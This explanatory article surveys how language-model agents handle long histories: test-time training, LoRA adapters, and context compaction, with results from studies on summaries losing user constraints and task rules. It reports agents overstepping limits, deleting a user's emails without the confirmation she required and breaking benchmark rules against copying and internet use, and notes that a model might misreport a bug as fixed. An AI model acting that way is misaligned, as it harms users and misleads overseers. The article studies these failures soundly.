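- If both copies level off far below the human, Sutskever's explanation is the most likely.

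The published results cover only part of this comparison. Lampinen and colleagues' results favour the prompt over ordinary fine-tuning for learning facts at short context lengths. On CL-bench, 2025 models often misapplied what they had just read, which suggests that a larger window alone would not have been enough for them. Patel's complaint is about months of practice at one job, which neither study tested.

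### Updating the weights during use

If prompts turn out to be insufficient, a model could change its weights as it works. One approach, test-time training, treats the text a model reads as training data. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) presents a version that works roughly as follows.

1. The model reads a block of text. Attention covers only a stretch of recent tokens.
2. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software compares these with the token that actually comes next.
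3. The software adjusts some of the weights so that the actual text would have been more probable: *W*<sub>new</sub> = *W*<sub>old</sub> − *η*∇*L*. Here *L* measures how badly the model predicted the block, ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights would increase *L* fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step.
4. The model reads the next block with the new weights. Attention can no longer reach the oldest text, but that text has left a trace in the weights.

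Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for this, so the researchers ran the same procedure on practice texts during training and chose starting weights from which a few small updates would help as much as possible. They call this meta-learning.

NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* (2026), a post by two of the researchers, reports results for models with 3 billion weights. At 128,000 tokens, the method predicted text slightly better than full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast, and at two million tokens it ran 35 times as fast. The time per token stays constant because the model never attends to the whole history. Earlier recurrent models also took constant time per token, but they fell behind full attention in prediction as the text got longer.

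The main drawback is slower training. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, meta-learning is 3.4 times slower than standard training on short texts, because FlashAttention doesn't support one of the calculations meta-learning needs. NVIDIA also concedes that this kind of memory is inexact, comparing the method to a student who years later remembers the ideas of a first lecture but not the lecturer's first word. Average prediction performance over all tokens is a poor test of exact recall, since most tokens depend on nearby text. A model like this could easily do worse than full attention at finding one account number in a long file.

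Other methods turn a document into a small, separate weight update called a LoRA adapter. The original weights stay fixed, and the software adds the product of two thin tables to a large table of weights. In Llama 2 70B, a table of 8,192 by 8,192 has about 67 million numbers. Two thin tables of 8,192 by 8 have 131,072 in total, or 0.2% as many. Adapters for two such large tables in each of the 80 layers would take up 42 MB, compared with 328 GB for the KV cache of a million tokens. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, these adapters could in principle store about 9 MB of information, more than a million-token prompt can hold.

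AI Central's *The Memory Problem* describes one such method, InfiniteICL, which three researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published in April 2025.

1. The model reads a segment of the text and writes questions and answers about it.
2. A selection step filters the pairs.
3. The software fine-tunes an adapter on the pairs that remain.
4. The model answers later questions with the adapter attached, and the segment no longer has to be in the prompt.

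The question-writing step resembles Lampinen and colleagues' remedy for fine-tuning, because the model works out what the text implies before training on it. According to AI Central, InfiniteICL shortened prompts by 90% while matching or beating the full text. On tasks of up to two million tokens, it did better than the full prompt with only 0.4% of the input, or about 8,000 tokens. Under the most extreme compression, it kept just over 62% of the full text's accuracy. These figures are second-hand, and a full prompt is easier to beat when context rot has already reduced the model's performance on it.

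Writing the questions and training on them takes time for every document. Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2026, is designed to avoid this delay by learning in advance how to turn a document into an adapter almost instantly.

### Forgetting, and what companies actually sell

The main danger of changing weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities. Each weight contributes to many things the model can do, so a training step that makes one contract more predictable can make the model worse at arithmetic. AI Central cites a comparison in which both InfiniteICL and a similar method, Temp-LoRA, caused such damage. The comparison comes from the work on a competing method, Latent Context Compilation, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It uses an adapter to compress a text into special tokens, a sixteenth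 as many as in the original text, and then discards the adapter.

Detaching an adapter restores the original model, so the damage lasts only as long as the adapter is in use. This may be enough for a single document. But a model learning a job over a year has to keep its updates and add to them every week, without losing its general abilities or what it learned earlier.

Changing weights also makes it harder to serve many customers. A provider can run many users' requests through one set of weights at the same time, but a model that learns from each user needs a separate set of updates for each one. Small adapters keep the memory required manageable, though the provider still has to train, store and load them. It would also have to check that a model it tested before release still behaves acceptably after a month of learning from one customer.

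As of October 2026, there is no public sign that any frontier model on sale updates its weights while it works for a user. Anthropic's interface leaves the weights unchanged between calls, and AI Central found in 2026 that the industry's practical answer to long histories was compaction. InfiniteICL has not led to a commercial product. In January, NVIDIA's researchers thought the field might reach a basic solution to long context within the year, but their published results were for a model with 3 billion weights, far smaller than the frontier models. Lessons from users can reach the weights when a developer trains its next model, but only months later, and in a model that every customer shares.

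## What a single compaction loses

Deployed models do not update their weights as they work, so they rely on the history in their context window to keep track of what they have done. When the window is nearly full, the harness has to shorten that history, and most coding agents ask a model to summarize it. The damage depends mainly on what the model will need later and whether it can find that information elsewhere.

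### One compaction, step by step

OpenAI's Codex compacts a conversation in four steps, as Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues describe in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Most other popular coding agents use much the same process.

1. The harness keeps track of the length of the history. When it passes a threshold somewhat below the size of the window, a compaction starts.
2. The harness sends the model the whole history with a fixed instruction to summarize it.
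3. The model writes the summary.
4. The harness replaces the history with the summary and continues the task.

The threshold for compaction varies. For Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, AWS's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The UK AI Security Institute's test harness compacts at 90% of the window by default, according to the institute's *Compaction*. Compaction has to start before the window is full, because the model that writes the summary must first read the whole conversation. If a cheaper model with a smaller window than the main one writes the summaries, the smaller window determines when compaction starts, according to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*.

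The instructions also differ. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of them. Anthropic asks the model for anything that would help it continue once the raw history is gone, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The coding tool Pi uses a template with headings for the goal, the user's constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. A developer can write a different instruction, which on AWS replaces the default entirely.

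Wang and colleagues had two open models summarize histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries averaged between 349 and 857 tokens, depending on the model, the instruction and the material. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were almost as long, so the longer histories kept a much smaller share of their text.

Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that the company's interface automatically drops everything before the summary, so developers don't have to delete the old messages.

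Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a type error. The model reads the file, changes line 42 and runs the tests. Some tests fail, and the long output triggers a compaction. The summary now has to include the request, the change and the test failures. If it leaves out the failures, the model may report that it has fixed the bug. The model could run the tests again, but only if something in the summary gives it a reason to.

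### Selecting passages and generating a summary

A harness can also shorten a history by keeping some passages and deleting the rest. Tirmazi and colleagues call this selection, as opposed to generation, in which a model writes new text. As an alternative to summarizing, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* points developers to a rule that clears old tool results. By default, the rule takes effect at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses with their results. Older requests stay in the context, but their results do not. Other selection methods drop the oldest messages or delete single tokens that carry little information. Claude Code combines selection and generation. It first tries measures that need less compute, such as shrinking large tool outputs, and summarizes only if they don't free enough space.

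Selection copies passages exactly, so unlike a summary it can't turn a guess into a fact, but generation can fit more into the same space. Suppose a project can use any of 1,024 known components, and the model must later list exactly which ones the project uses. A generator can write one bit per component, 1 for used and 0 for unused, which takes 1,024 bits. A selector can only keep or drop the components' names, which take 10 bits each, so it needs 10,240 bits for a project that uses all of them.

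Tirmazi and colleagues prove that no encoding avoids this, even one where keeping no names means "all of them". There are exactly as many sets of names as possible projects, so every set must stand for one project, including the set of all 1,024 names. That set must stand for the project that uses every component, because no other project has all those names to keep. For *n* components, selection therefore needs log<sub>2</sub> *n* times as much space as generation in the worst case. For a project with only 50 components, the names take 500 bits, and keeping them is the better method.

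### Why agents do not summarize again for each question

A harness that stores the full history could write a new summary after seeing each question. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Reading the history costs $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5, so each question costs $13. Writing the summary takes about 26 minutes at about 65 tokens per second.

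The 26 minutes come entirely from the assumed length of the summary. A 1,000-token summary would take 15 seconds to write and cost 5 cents. A model that has just read 800,000 tokens could also answer the question without a summary. The $8 for reading is harder to avoid. Caching can reduce it, but one user request can lead to dozens of calls, and the history keeps growing. Most agents therefore summarize once and carry the summary forward, even when they store the full history.

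### The smallest sufficient summary

The model writes the summary before anyone knows which questions will come later. If the only question were whether the tests passed, the summary would need just one bit. If the history contains 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts and a question could be about any one of them, the summary needs 1,000 bits to answer without error. Allowing one wrong answer in ten reduces this only to about 530 bits.

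Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades as one-way communication. Alice has some data, *X*, and Bob has a question, *q*, that Alice doesn't know. Alice sends Bob one message and Bob answers. The one-way communication complexity of the problem, *R<sub>ε</sub>*, is the length in bits of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an error rate of at most *ε* for every possible *X* and *q*. Alice and Bob may share random numbers.

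Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient summary has exactly this length. A compaction method has two functions. *C* turns the history *X* into a summary *m* = *C*(*X*), and *I* uses the summary to answer a question *q*, giving *I*(*m*, *q*). Alice can use *C* to write her message and Bob can use *I* to answer, so every compaction method gives a communication method with the same length and the same errors. The reverse also holds. The proof is short because the two problems are mathematically the same, and it allows known results about communication to be applied to compaction.

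Such a lower bound applies to every model, however capable, because no reader can extract information that the summary doesn't contain. An upper bound is less useful because it shows that a good summary exists, but not that a language model can write or read it. A second version of the theorem covers histories and questions drawn from a known distribution and measures the average error. This version is closer to ordinary work, in which the next steps are often easy to guess. Neither version covers a questioner who reads the summary first and asks about what is missing. They also don't cover an agent that can look things up in its files or a stored log, because Bob then has more than Alice's message.

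### Lists that do not compress

Set membership is a simple case with a known bound. The history contains a list of *N* strings, and the model must later say whether a given string was on it. Suppose the model must recognize every string on the list but may wrongly accept a fraction *ε* of the others. The summary then needs at least

*N* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*) bits.

The bound follows from a counting argument. With any one summary, the model accepts about a fraction *ε* of all strings. The chance that *N* random strings all fall within that fraction is about *ε<sup>N</sup>*, so one summary works for only that share of the possible lists. Covering all the lists takes about (1/*ε*)<sup>*N*</sup> different summaries, and distinguishing them takes *N* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*) bits.

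A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, comes within a factor of 1.44 of this bound. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To record a string, a program applies several hash functions, formulas that each turn text into a random-looking position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a string, it looks at the bits at that string's positions. If any of them is 0, the string was never recorded. If all are 1, the program treats the string as recorded, which can be wrong because other strings may have set those bits. With 10 bits per recorded string, fewer than 1% of unrecorded strings are mistaken for recorded ones, whatever their length.

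A slightly different question can remove this saving. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has recorded which outside packages a project depends on. The user then supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. Because the list could contain just one package, and any package at all, a summary that never leads to a wrong answer must determine the project's packages exactly.

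Accepting a few errors does not help much, because they add up over the user's list. A filter that is wrong about 1% of unused packages would raise at least one false alarm 63% of the time on a list of 100 such packages. If the project uses 200 of about four million packages, each name takes 22 bits. Listing all 200 names takes 4,400 bits, and the best exact code takes about 3,150. A Bloom filter with a 1% chance of any false alarm on a list of 1,000 unused packages takes about 4,800 bits, which is more than listing the names.

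So useful compression isn't possible here, but the agent may not need it. Two hundred package names take up little of a context window, and a project usually lists its dependencies in a file the agent can reread. The result matters when a list is long and exists only in the conversation.

### Fifteen thousand web addresses

Tirmazi and colleagues tested Anthropic's compaction service on such a list. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in a conversation with Claude Opus 4.8. In the compaction instruction, they said that the summary would be used only to answer membership questions and could represent the list in any way. They then asked 200 questions, each in a separate request that contained only the summary. Half the questions were about addresses on the list, and half were about other addresses from the same public dataset. They ran the test three times with different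 addresses.

The summaries were about 14 kilobits, or roughly 1,800 characters. The model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions wrong, no better than tossing a coin. A Bloom filter of the same size would get about a third wrong. With the full list still in the prompt, the model got only 2% wrong, so the compaction caused nearly all the errors.

In each summary, Opus 4.8 wrote that it could not store the list and instead described its general character, mentioning fake PayPal pages, malware addresses, genealogy sites and Canadian hockey. Tirmazi and colleagues consider the dataset a favourable case because web addresses share patterns that make them easier to compress. But the unrecorded addresses came from the same dataset and shared those patterns, so nobody could use even a perfect description of the list's character to tell them from the recorded ones.

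The summaries also held less than one bit per address. A 150,000-bit Bloom filter, about a fiftieth the size of the list, would have given far better answers. It is not known whether a language model can decode a Bloom filter placed in its prompt, but a program outside the model could do it easily.

A long list of arbitrary items is about the hardest material to summarize, because every item is a separate fact and none is more likely to come up later than the others. In a coding session, by contrast, much of the text is repetitive, the next steps suggest what matters, and the files still exist after compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues describe their test as a snapshot of one service on one kind of question. It is good evidence that summaries lose arbitrary details, but it is no reason to expect an error rate near 50% in ordinary work.

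### Instructions that disappear

Wang and colleagues tested whether side constraints survive compaction. These are a user's standing instructions about how to do a task, such as "show me the draft before sending anything". The work followed a reported incident in February 2026, in which an agent deleted a user's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting.

In their version, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested deletions. The user had told it not to act until told to. At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the conversation with Pi's template and then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the model never deleted emails before compaction, but it did afterward in 30. The summary kept the constraint in 25 sessions, and the model deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where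 the summary dropped it. Repeating the constraint after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the final message, so they are not 100 independent trials.

A larger test placed one of 15 constraints in the first user message of a long history, about 100,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b and 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how often the summaries produced by some of the methods still contained the constraint.

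| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the five latest turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's instruction | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's template | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's instruction | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's template | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average over all methods was 17%, or about 23% without the two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The chat results are hard to apply to normal use because the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens, so the constraint came from the start of what looked like a long series of unrelated chats. But the research histories for gpt-oss-120b were each a single session, and the model still lost at least four in five constraints.

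Pi's template has a heading for constraints, which probably explains its better results on tool use and research. Adding an explicit request to preserve constraints to Anthropic's instruction raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 1.3% to 24.8% on the chats. With Pi's template on tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last one. Rates were also higher for shorter histories, with the best reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens.

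Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints from real software issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. However, when the researchers offered a model two ways to proceed, it chose the one that followed the constraint 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when they restated the constraint. Many real constraints require what a model would probably do anyway, so losing the text often did no harm.

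The most effective remedy was to record constraints separately from the summary. A small model read each user message as it arrived and added any constraint to a list, which the harness appended to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of constraints in the three settings.

### Finishing a task after compaction

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could finish its work from a summary, which tests of the summary's contents don't show. They used 79 difficult web searches, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks, keeping only tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They then stopped a successful run 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through and had one of twelve models compact the history to a tenth of its length. The original agent continued from the summary, with the files as they were at that point. It could take only as many further actions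 as the successful run had needed.

The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models. The results by stopping point differ sharply between searches and repairs. The table compares them with control runs in which the agent received the task but no summary.

| Condition | Stopped at 25% | Stopped at 50% | Stopped at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
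| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, current files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, current files, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

In a search, the agent's findings exist only in the text of the conversation, so the later the compaction, the more findings the summary has to carry and the fewer actions remain to recover any that are lost. In a repair, the agent also saves its progress in the files. When repairs were stopped at the 75% point, the agent had already edited at least one file in 88% of cases, and many continuations needed only one or two more actions. Late compactions harmed coding less than earlier ones, but they still left about one task in seven unfinished, although the agent had solved every task before.

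The early coding result is surprising because the agent did slightly worse with a summary than without one. The histories at that point averaged only 2,300 tokens, so the summaries had room for about 230. No harness in ordinary use would compact so early.

The limit on actions also makes the losses look larger. The agent had solved every coding task three times, but when it restarted from the original files with three quarters of the actions, it solved only 48.5%. In more than 90% of the failures after compaction, the agent ran out of actions. The main results include no runs that continued with the full history under the same limit, so they don't show how much of the drop from 100% to 56.7% is due to compaction. The gain from a summary on search tasks, about 26 points at every stage, is more reliable because both conditions had the same limit.

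Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol list the items in each history that the agent needed to continue, about 28 per task. The summaries preserved 69% of these items, omitted 25% and distorted 6%. Among the failed runs, those whose summary lacked an important fact were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. When a summary instead distorted the history by presenting a guess as settled, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong answer.

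### How less text can help

Compaction also shortens the prompt, which reduces context rot. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest how large this benefit can be. On the tool-use histories, they asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that violated it. The model chose correctly 46.1% of the time when the history had never contained the constraint, 65.1% when the constraint was at the start of the full history, and 98.3% when it came after a summary, right before the question. Some of this improvement comes from the constraint's position rather than the shorter prompt.

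For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the corresponding figures were 44.5%, 45.7% and 99.9%, so the constraint in the full history had almost no effect on its choices. It chose correctly 59.8% of the time after an ordinary compaction, although only 18.5% of the summaries kept the constraint.

These figures give a rough break-even point. Let *c*<sub>none</sub>, *c*<sub>long</sub> and *c*<sub>short</sub> be the rates of correct choices without the constraint, with it in the full history, and with it after a summary. If a summary keeps the constraint with probability *k*, compaction improves the result when

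*k* > (*c*<sub>long</sub> − *c*<sub>none</sub>) / (*c*<sub>short</sub> − *c*<sub>none</sub>).

For gpt-oss-120b, the break-even point is 19.0/52.2, or about 36%. In another experiment, where the model wrote its own replies and tool calls, the three rates were 27.8%, 73.4% and 99.7%, which raises the break-even point to 63%. Both figures are probably too low, since a constraint inside a summary is less prominent than one right before the question. The break-even point also rises as models get better at using long prompts. If a model followed instructions equally well at any length, *c*<sub>long</sub> would equal *c*<sub>short</sub>, and a summary would have to keep every constraint to match the full history.

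## How loss builds up over repeated compaction

A long project can take dozens of compactions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set coding agents to compact at 160,000 tokens in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, and one model averaged 28 compactions per run. From the second compaction on, the model summarizes a history that begins with an earlier summary. Anything that summary left out will be missing from the next one too, unless the agent comes across it again.

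### Why a second summary can't recover what the first one lost

Information theorists call the underlying rule the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be something the model will need later, *H* the full history, *S*<sub>1</sub> a summary of *H*, and *S*<sub>2</sub> a summary of *S*<sub>1</sub>. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *S*) is the number of bits by which knowing *S* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Then

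*I*(*Y*; *S*<sub>2</sub>) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *S*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *H*).

Rewriting a summary can't add information about the original history that the summary doesn't contain. Suppose the history limits a program to seven retries of a failed request, and every limit from one to eight was equally likely beforehand. The history then contains 3 bits of information about the limit. If the first summary records only that the limit is above four, it contains 1 bit, and no later summary of that summary can recover the other 2. The model may correctly guess seven, but it could have made the same guess from the first summary.

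The inequality applies only if the second summary draws only on the first. In practice, the second compaction also covers the work the agent has done since the first. If the agent has reread a settings file that gives the limit, the number is back in the prompt and the next summary can include it.

The inequality also doesn't determine how fast information disappears, since a second summary that copies the first word for word loses nothing further. Estimating the rate requires a model of what each round of compaction removes.

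### The simplest model of accumulation

Suppose that every fact in the summary has the same probability *r* of surviving each compaction. The expected share of the original facts left after *k* rounds is then *r<sup>k</sup>*. If *r* is 0.9, 81% are left after two rounds, 35% after ten and 4% after thirty. If *r* is 0.99, 90% are left after ten rounds and 74% after thirty, so a small improvement in each compaction preserves many more facts over a long project.

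A fixed-size summary can produce a constant *r*. Suppose the summary has room for 90 facts, 10 new facts arrive between compactions, and the model drops 10 of the 100 at random. Each fact then has a 90% chance of surviving a compaction. If the harness compacts half as often, 20 new facts arrive each time and *r* falls to 90/110, or 82%. After 100 new facts, 35% of the original facts remain with ten compactions and 37% with five. The frequency of compaction hardly matters in this example, because the loss comes from the amount of new material that has to fit in the same space.

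The lost share, 1 − *r<sup>k</sup>*, grows more slowly with every round because fewer facts remain to be lost. Real summaries don't select facts at random, though, and a model that can identify important facts should keep them far longer than the formula predicts.

### Three rules over thirty compactions

Salle and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of repeated compaction with recent models. They ran tasks from three benchmarks in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. Three of the models they used, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, have context windows of about a million tokens. The fourth, the older GPT-5.3-Codex, has a window of 400,000.

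- PaperBench asks an agent to write the code needed to reproduce a machine learning paper. The researchers used three of its 20 papers.
- ProgramBench asks it to rebuild a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. They used two file managers.
- PostTrainBench gives it ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model through further training. They used two models and three target tests.

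They ran each task twice in each setting and varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run, GPT-5.4 averaged 15 and Opus 4.6 averaged five. At the highest, no model averaged more than two. Gemini averaged one or fewer at every threshold, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

The ProgramBench prompt forbids the agent from copying the original program into its submission or accessing the internet, and requires it to write an original implementation. These rules appear once, at the start of the history. Because the summary replaces the whole history, the rules stay in context only if the summary includes them. OpenCode's instructions for writing summaries include an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

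Claude Sonnet 5 checked whether each summary still included each rule. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand and mostly agreed with the model. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the model had marked a rule as present that the researcher found missing, so the real losses may be slightly larger. The researchers added a third program, the Lua interpreter, for this analysis.

The table shows the average number of missing rules and the share still present. The last two columns are calculated. One assumes that the first round's loss repeats at every compaction. The other assumes that 60% of the rules each have a 95% chance of surviving a round, and the remaining 40% each have a 31% chance.

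| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share present | Constant rate | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 2.6% | 36% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% | 28% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | 0.002% | 13% |

A constant loss rate would have left under 3% of the rules by the tenth compaction, but about 36% remained. The two-group calculation comes much closer, but its rates were chosen to fit, so the match is not evidence for those particular numbers. It does show how the average can fall steeply at first and slowly later. Easily lost rules disappear in the first few rounds, leaving those the model tends to keep.

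The three rules were omitted at similar rates. In 1,660 compactions for which Salle and colleagues give separate counts, the rule against copying was missing 77% of the time, the internet rule 79% and the originality rule 82%. The models differed much more. Summaries by Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules, and none omitted all three. The averages were 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose summaries omitted all three rules 80% of the time. The format of earlier summaries may also contribute, because a model may simply copy an existing rules section into the next summary but has nothing to copy if that section is missing.

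The differences between models also make the later rows hard to interpret. Opus 4.6 compacted much less often than the GPT models, so the late compactions come mostly from models that dropped more rules from the start. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 probably comes from this change in which models are averaged. Few runs remain past the 28th compaction. The table gives good evidence that task rules can disappear from summaries, but weaker evidence of how quickly any one agent loses them.

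### Why the benchmark scores barely moved

Despite these losses, the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were similar at every threshold. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with frequent compaction on PaperBench, where it scored 0.38 at a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Its ProgramBench scores stayed about the same, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show an effect for any model.

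Salle and colleagues attribute the flat scores to the benchmarks, which they call compaction-friendly because the goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent can reread its progress in files. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that late compactions did less harm to software repairs than to web searches. By contrast, in a test that Salle and colleagues cite, a summarizing agent built on GPT-5 scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input, although it scored 70.5 on a set of difficult searches.

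The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Each PaperBench score rests on about six runs, two on each of three papers. The compaction thresholds for the million-token models ranged only from 16% to 38% of the window. Earlier compaction also shortens the prompts, which may have reduced context rot and offset some of the harm from lost information.

The researchers also compared compaction methods at 160,000 tokens, and none beat the default summary. Deleting the models' earlier reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower Opus 4.6's. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries had the same effect on GPT-5.4 and cut GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to 0.18, while Opus 4.6 again scored about the same. A compaction method that works for one model may therefore fail with another.

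A benchmark score also doesn't measure whether an agent followed the rules. When the researchers gave a score of zero to every run in which an agent broke one, scores fell as compactions accumulated, from 0.03 below the task average with no compaction to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. Longer runs have more compactions and more opportunities to break a rule, so this doesn't show that compaction caused the drop. In a more direct test on ProgramBench, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases after the summary omitted it and in 0.3% of cases after the summary kept it. There were only 26 violations, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Compaction can't be the main explanation for Opus 4.6's violations, because in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule, it did so before the first compaction.

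### Instructions from real users

The benchmarks have no user who adds instructions along the way, so Salle and colleagues also studied SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents. From 44 sessions with at least one compaction, they had a model extract 269 constraints that the user had stated before a compaction and that still applied. The next summary preserved 81% of them.

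The losses depended heavily on the type of instruction. Summaries omitted 6.2% of requirements about what to build, such as a button or a warning message, 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent may touch. With a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but requirements about what to build still had the lowest loss.

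The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. It has to know what to build, but it can easily continue without knowing that a certain folder is off limits. An agent may also find traces of a requested feature in its own code, whereas a rule against touching something leaves none.

The 81% from SWE-chat is much higher than the 17% Wang and colleagues found in their tests of side constraints, which used longer, partly artificial histories and smaller models. The SWE-chat figure is probably the better guide for a current coding agent in ordinary use, but it covers a single compaction. Nobody has yet published the same measurement for a user's tenth compaction.

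The effect on behaviour is uncertain here too. When an omitted constraint became relevant again, the agent violated it in 7 of 24 cases (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for preserved constraints. With numbers this small, the difference may well be due to chance.

### Whether the loss speeds up

Under *r<sup>k</sup>*, each compaction adds less to the total loss than the one before. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat compaction as a rate-distortion problem, a trade-off between the size of a compressed version and the harm done by what it leaves out. They predict that an agent's errors on the final task will instead grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions if summaries permanently replace the originals. If the agent can retrieve the originals, they expect errors to stay flat.

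Their mathematics doesn't establish this prediction. They derive a lower bound on the error rate,

*P<sub>e</sub>* ≥ (*H*(*Y* | *Q*) − *B* − 1) / log |𝒴|,

where *H*(*Y* | *Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, *B* is the size of the memory in bits and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. The bound depends on how much the memory can hold, but the number of compactions doesn't appear in it. The same minimum applies to a memory made in one round and to one of the same size made in thirty.

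Errors could still accumulate faster with each round under some conditions. If a summary mentions a fact in three places, and each mention independently has a 10% chance of disappearing in a round, the chance that all three are gone is 0.1% after one round, 0.7% after two and 2% after three. An agent might then work normally through several compactions before deteriorating. GPT-5.3-Codex may be an example, since its scores declined only from about the eighth compaction on, although longer runs may have been harder anyway.

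Colaco and Lahjouji tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. The model read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its notes at varying frequencies. When each summary overwrote the last, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts at the end. When it could search an archive of the original text, it recalled about 95%, regardless of how often it had compacted its notes.

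This supports the distinction between permanent and recoverable loss. It doesn't show errors growing faster than linearly, because the summarizing version lost about half the facts at every frequency, although it did worst at the highest one. In the ProgramBench data, loss slowed after the first compaction. Summaries lacked an average of 0.92 rules after one compaction, and the next nine added only about one more. Missing rules and task errors are different quantities, so this doesn't refute the prediction that errors grow faster than linearly, but there is currently little evidence for it.

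An experiment with larger steps had mixed results. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project decisions in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. Each decision went against the usual default, such as using Python 3.11 instead of 3.12, and came up only once. They then summarized the conversation three times, adding more work between rounds. The table gives averages over five runs.

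| Round | Total compression | Decisions still correct | Survival in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 17 times | 62% | 68% |
| 3 | 31 times | 46% | 74% |

The second round did more damage than the first, although it compressed the text much less. This is probably because a raw conversation contains a lot of filler, which the first summary could drop with little loss, while later summaries had to remove important content. After the second round, survival improved slightly. Because total compression increased with every round, the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of having less space, and a single compaction to a thirty-first of the length might have lost just as much.

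Zahn and Chana propose their own storage system as the remedy, and some of their other figures are hard to reconcile. They report that the model answered 40% of questions about 2,000 facts after summarizing them in about 3,000 characters. At their original length, only 54 of the facts, or less than 3%, would fit in that space. Yet in a later table, Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently the same model, scores 0% after only five- to twentyfold compression. The decline over three rounds is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve caution.

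### When the loss levels off

Some information can survive any number of compactions, provided the share lost in each round shrinks fast enough. If round *i* loses a share *l<sub>i</sub>* of what remains, the share that survives *k* rounds is (1 − *l*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *l*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *l<sub>k</sub>*). If the loss is 10% in the first round and halves each round after that, the surviving share levels off at about 81%.

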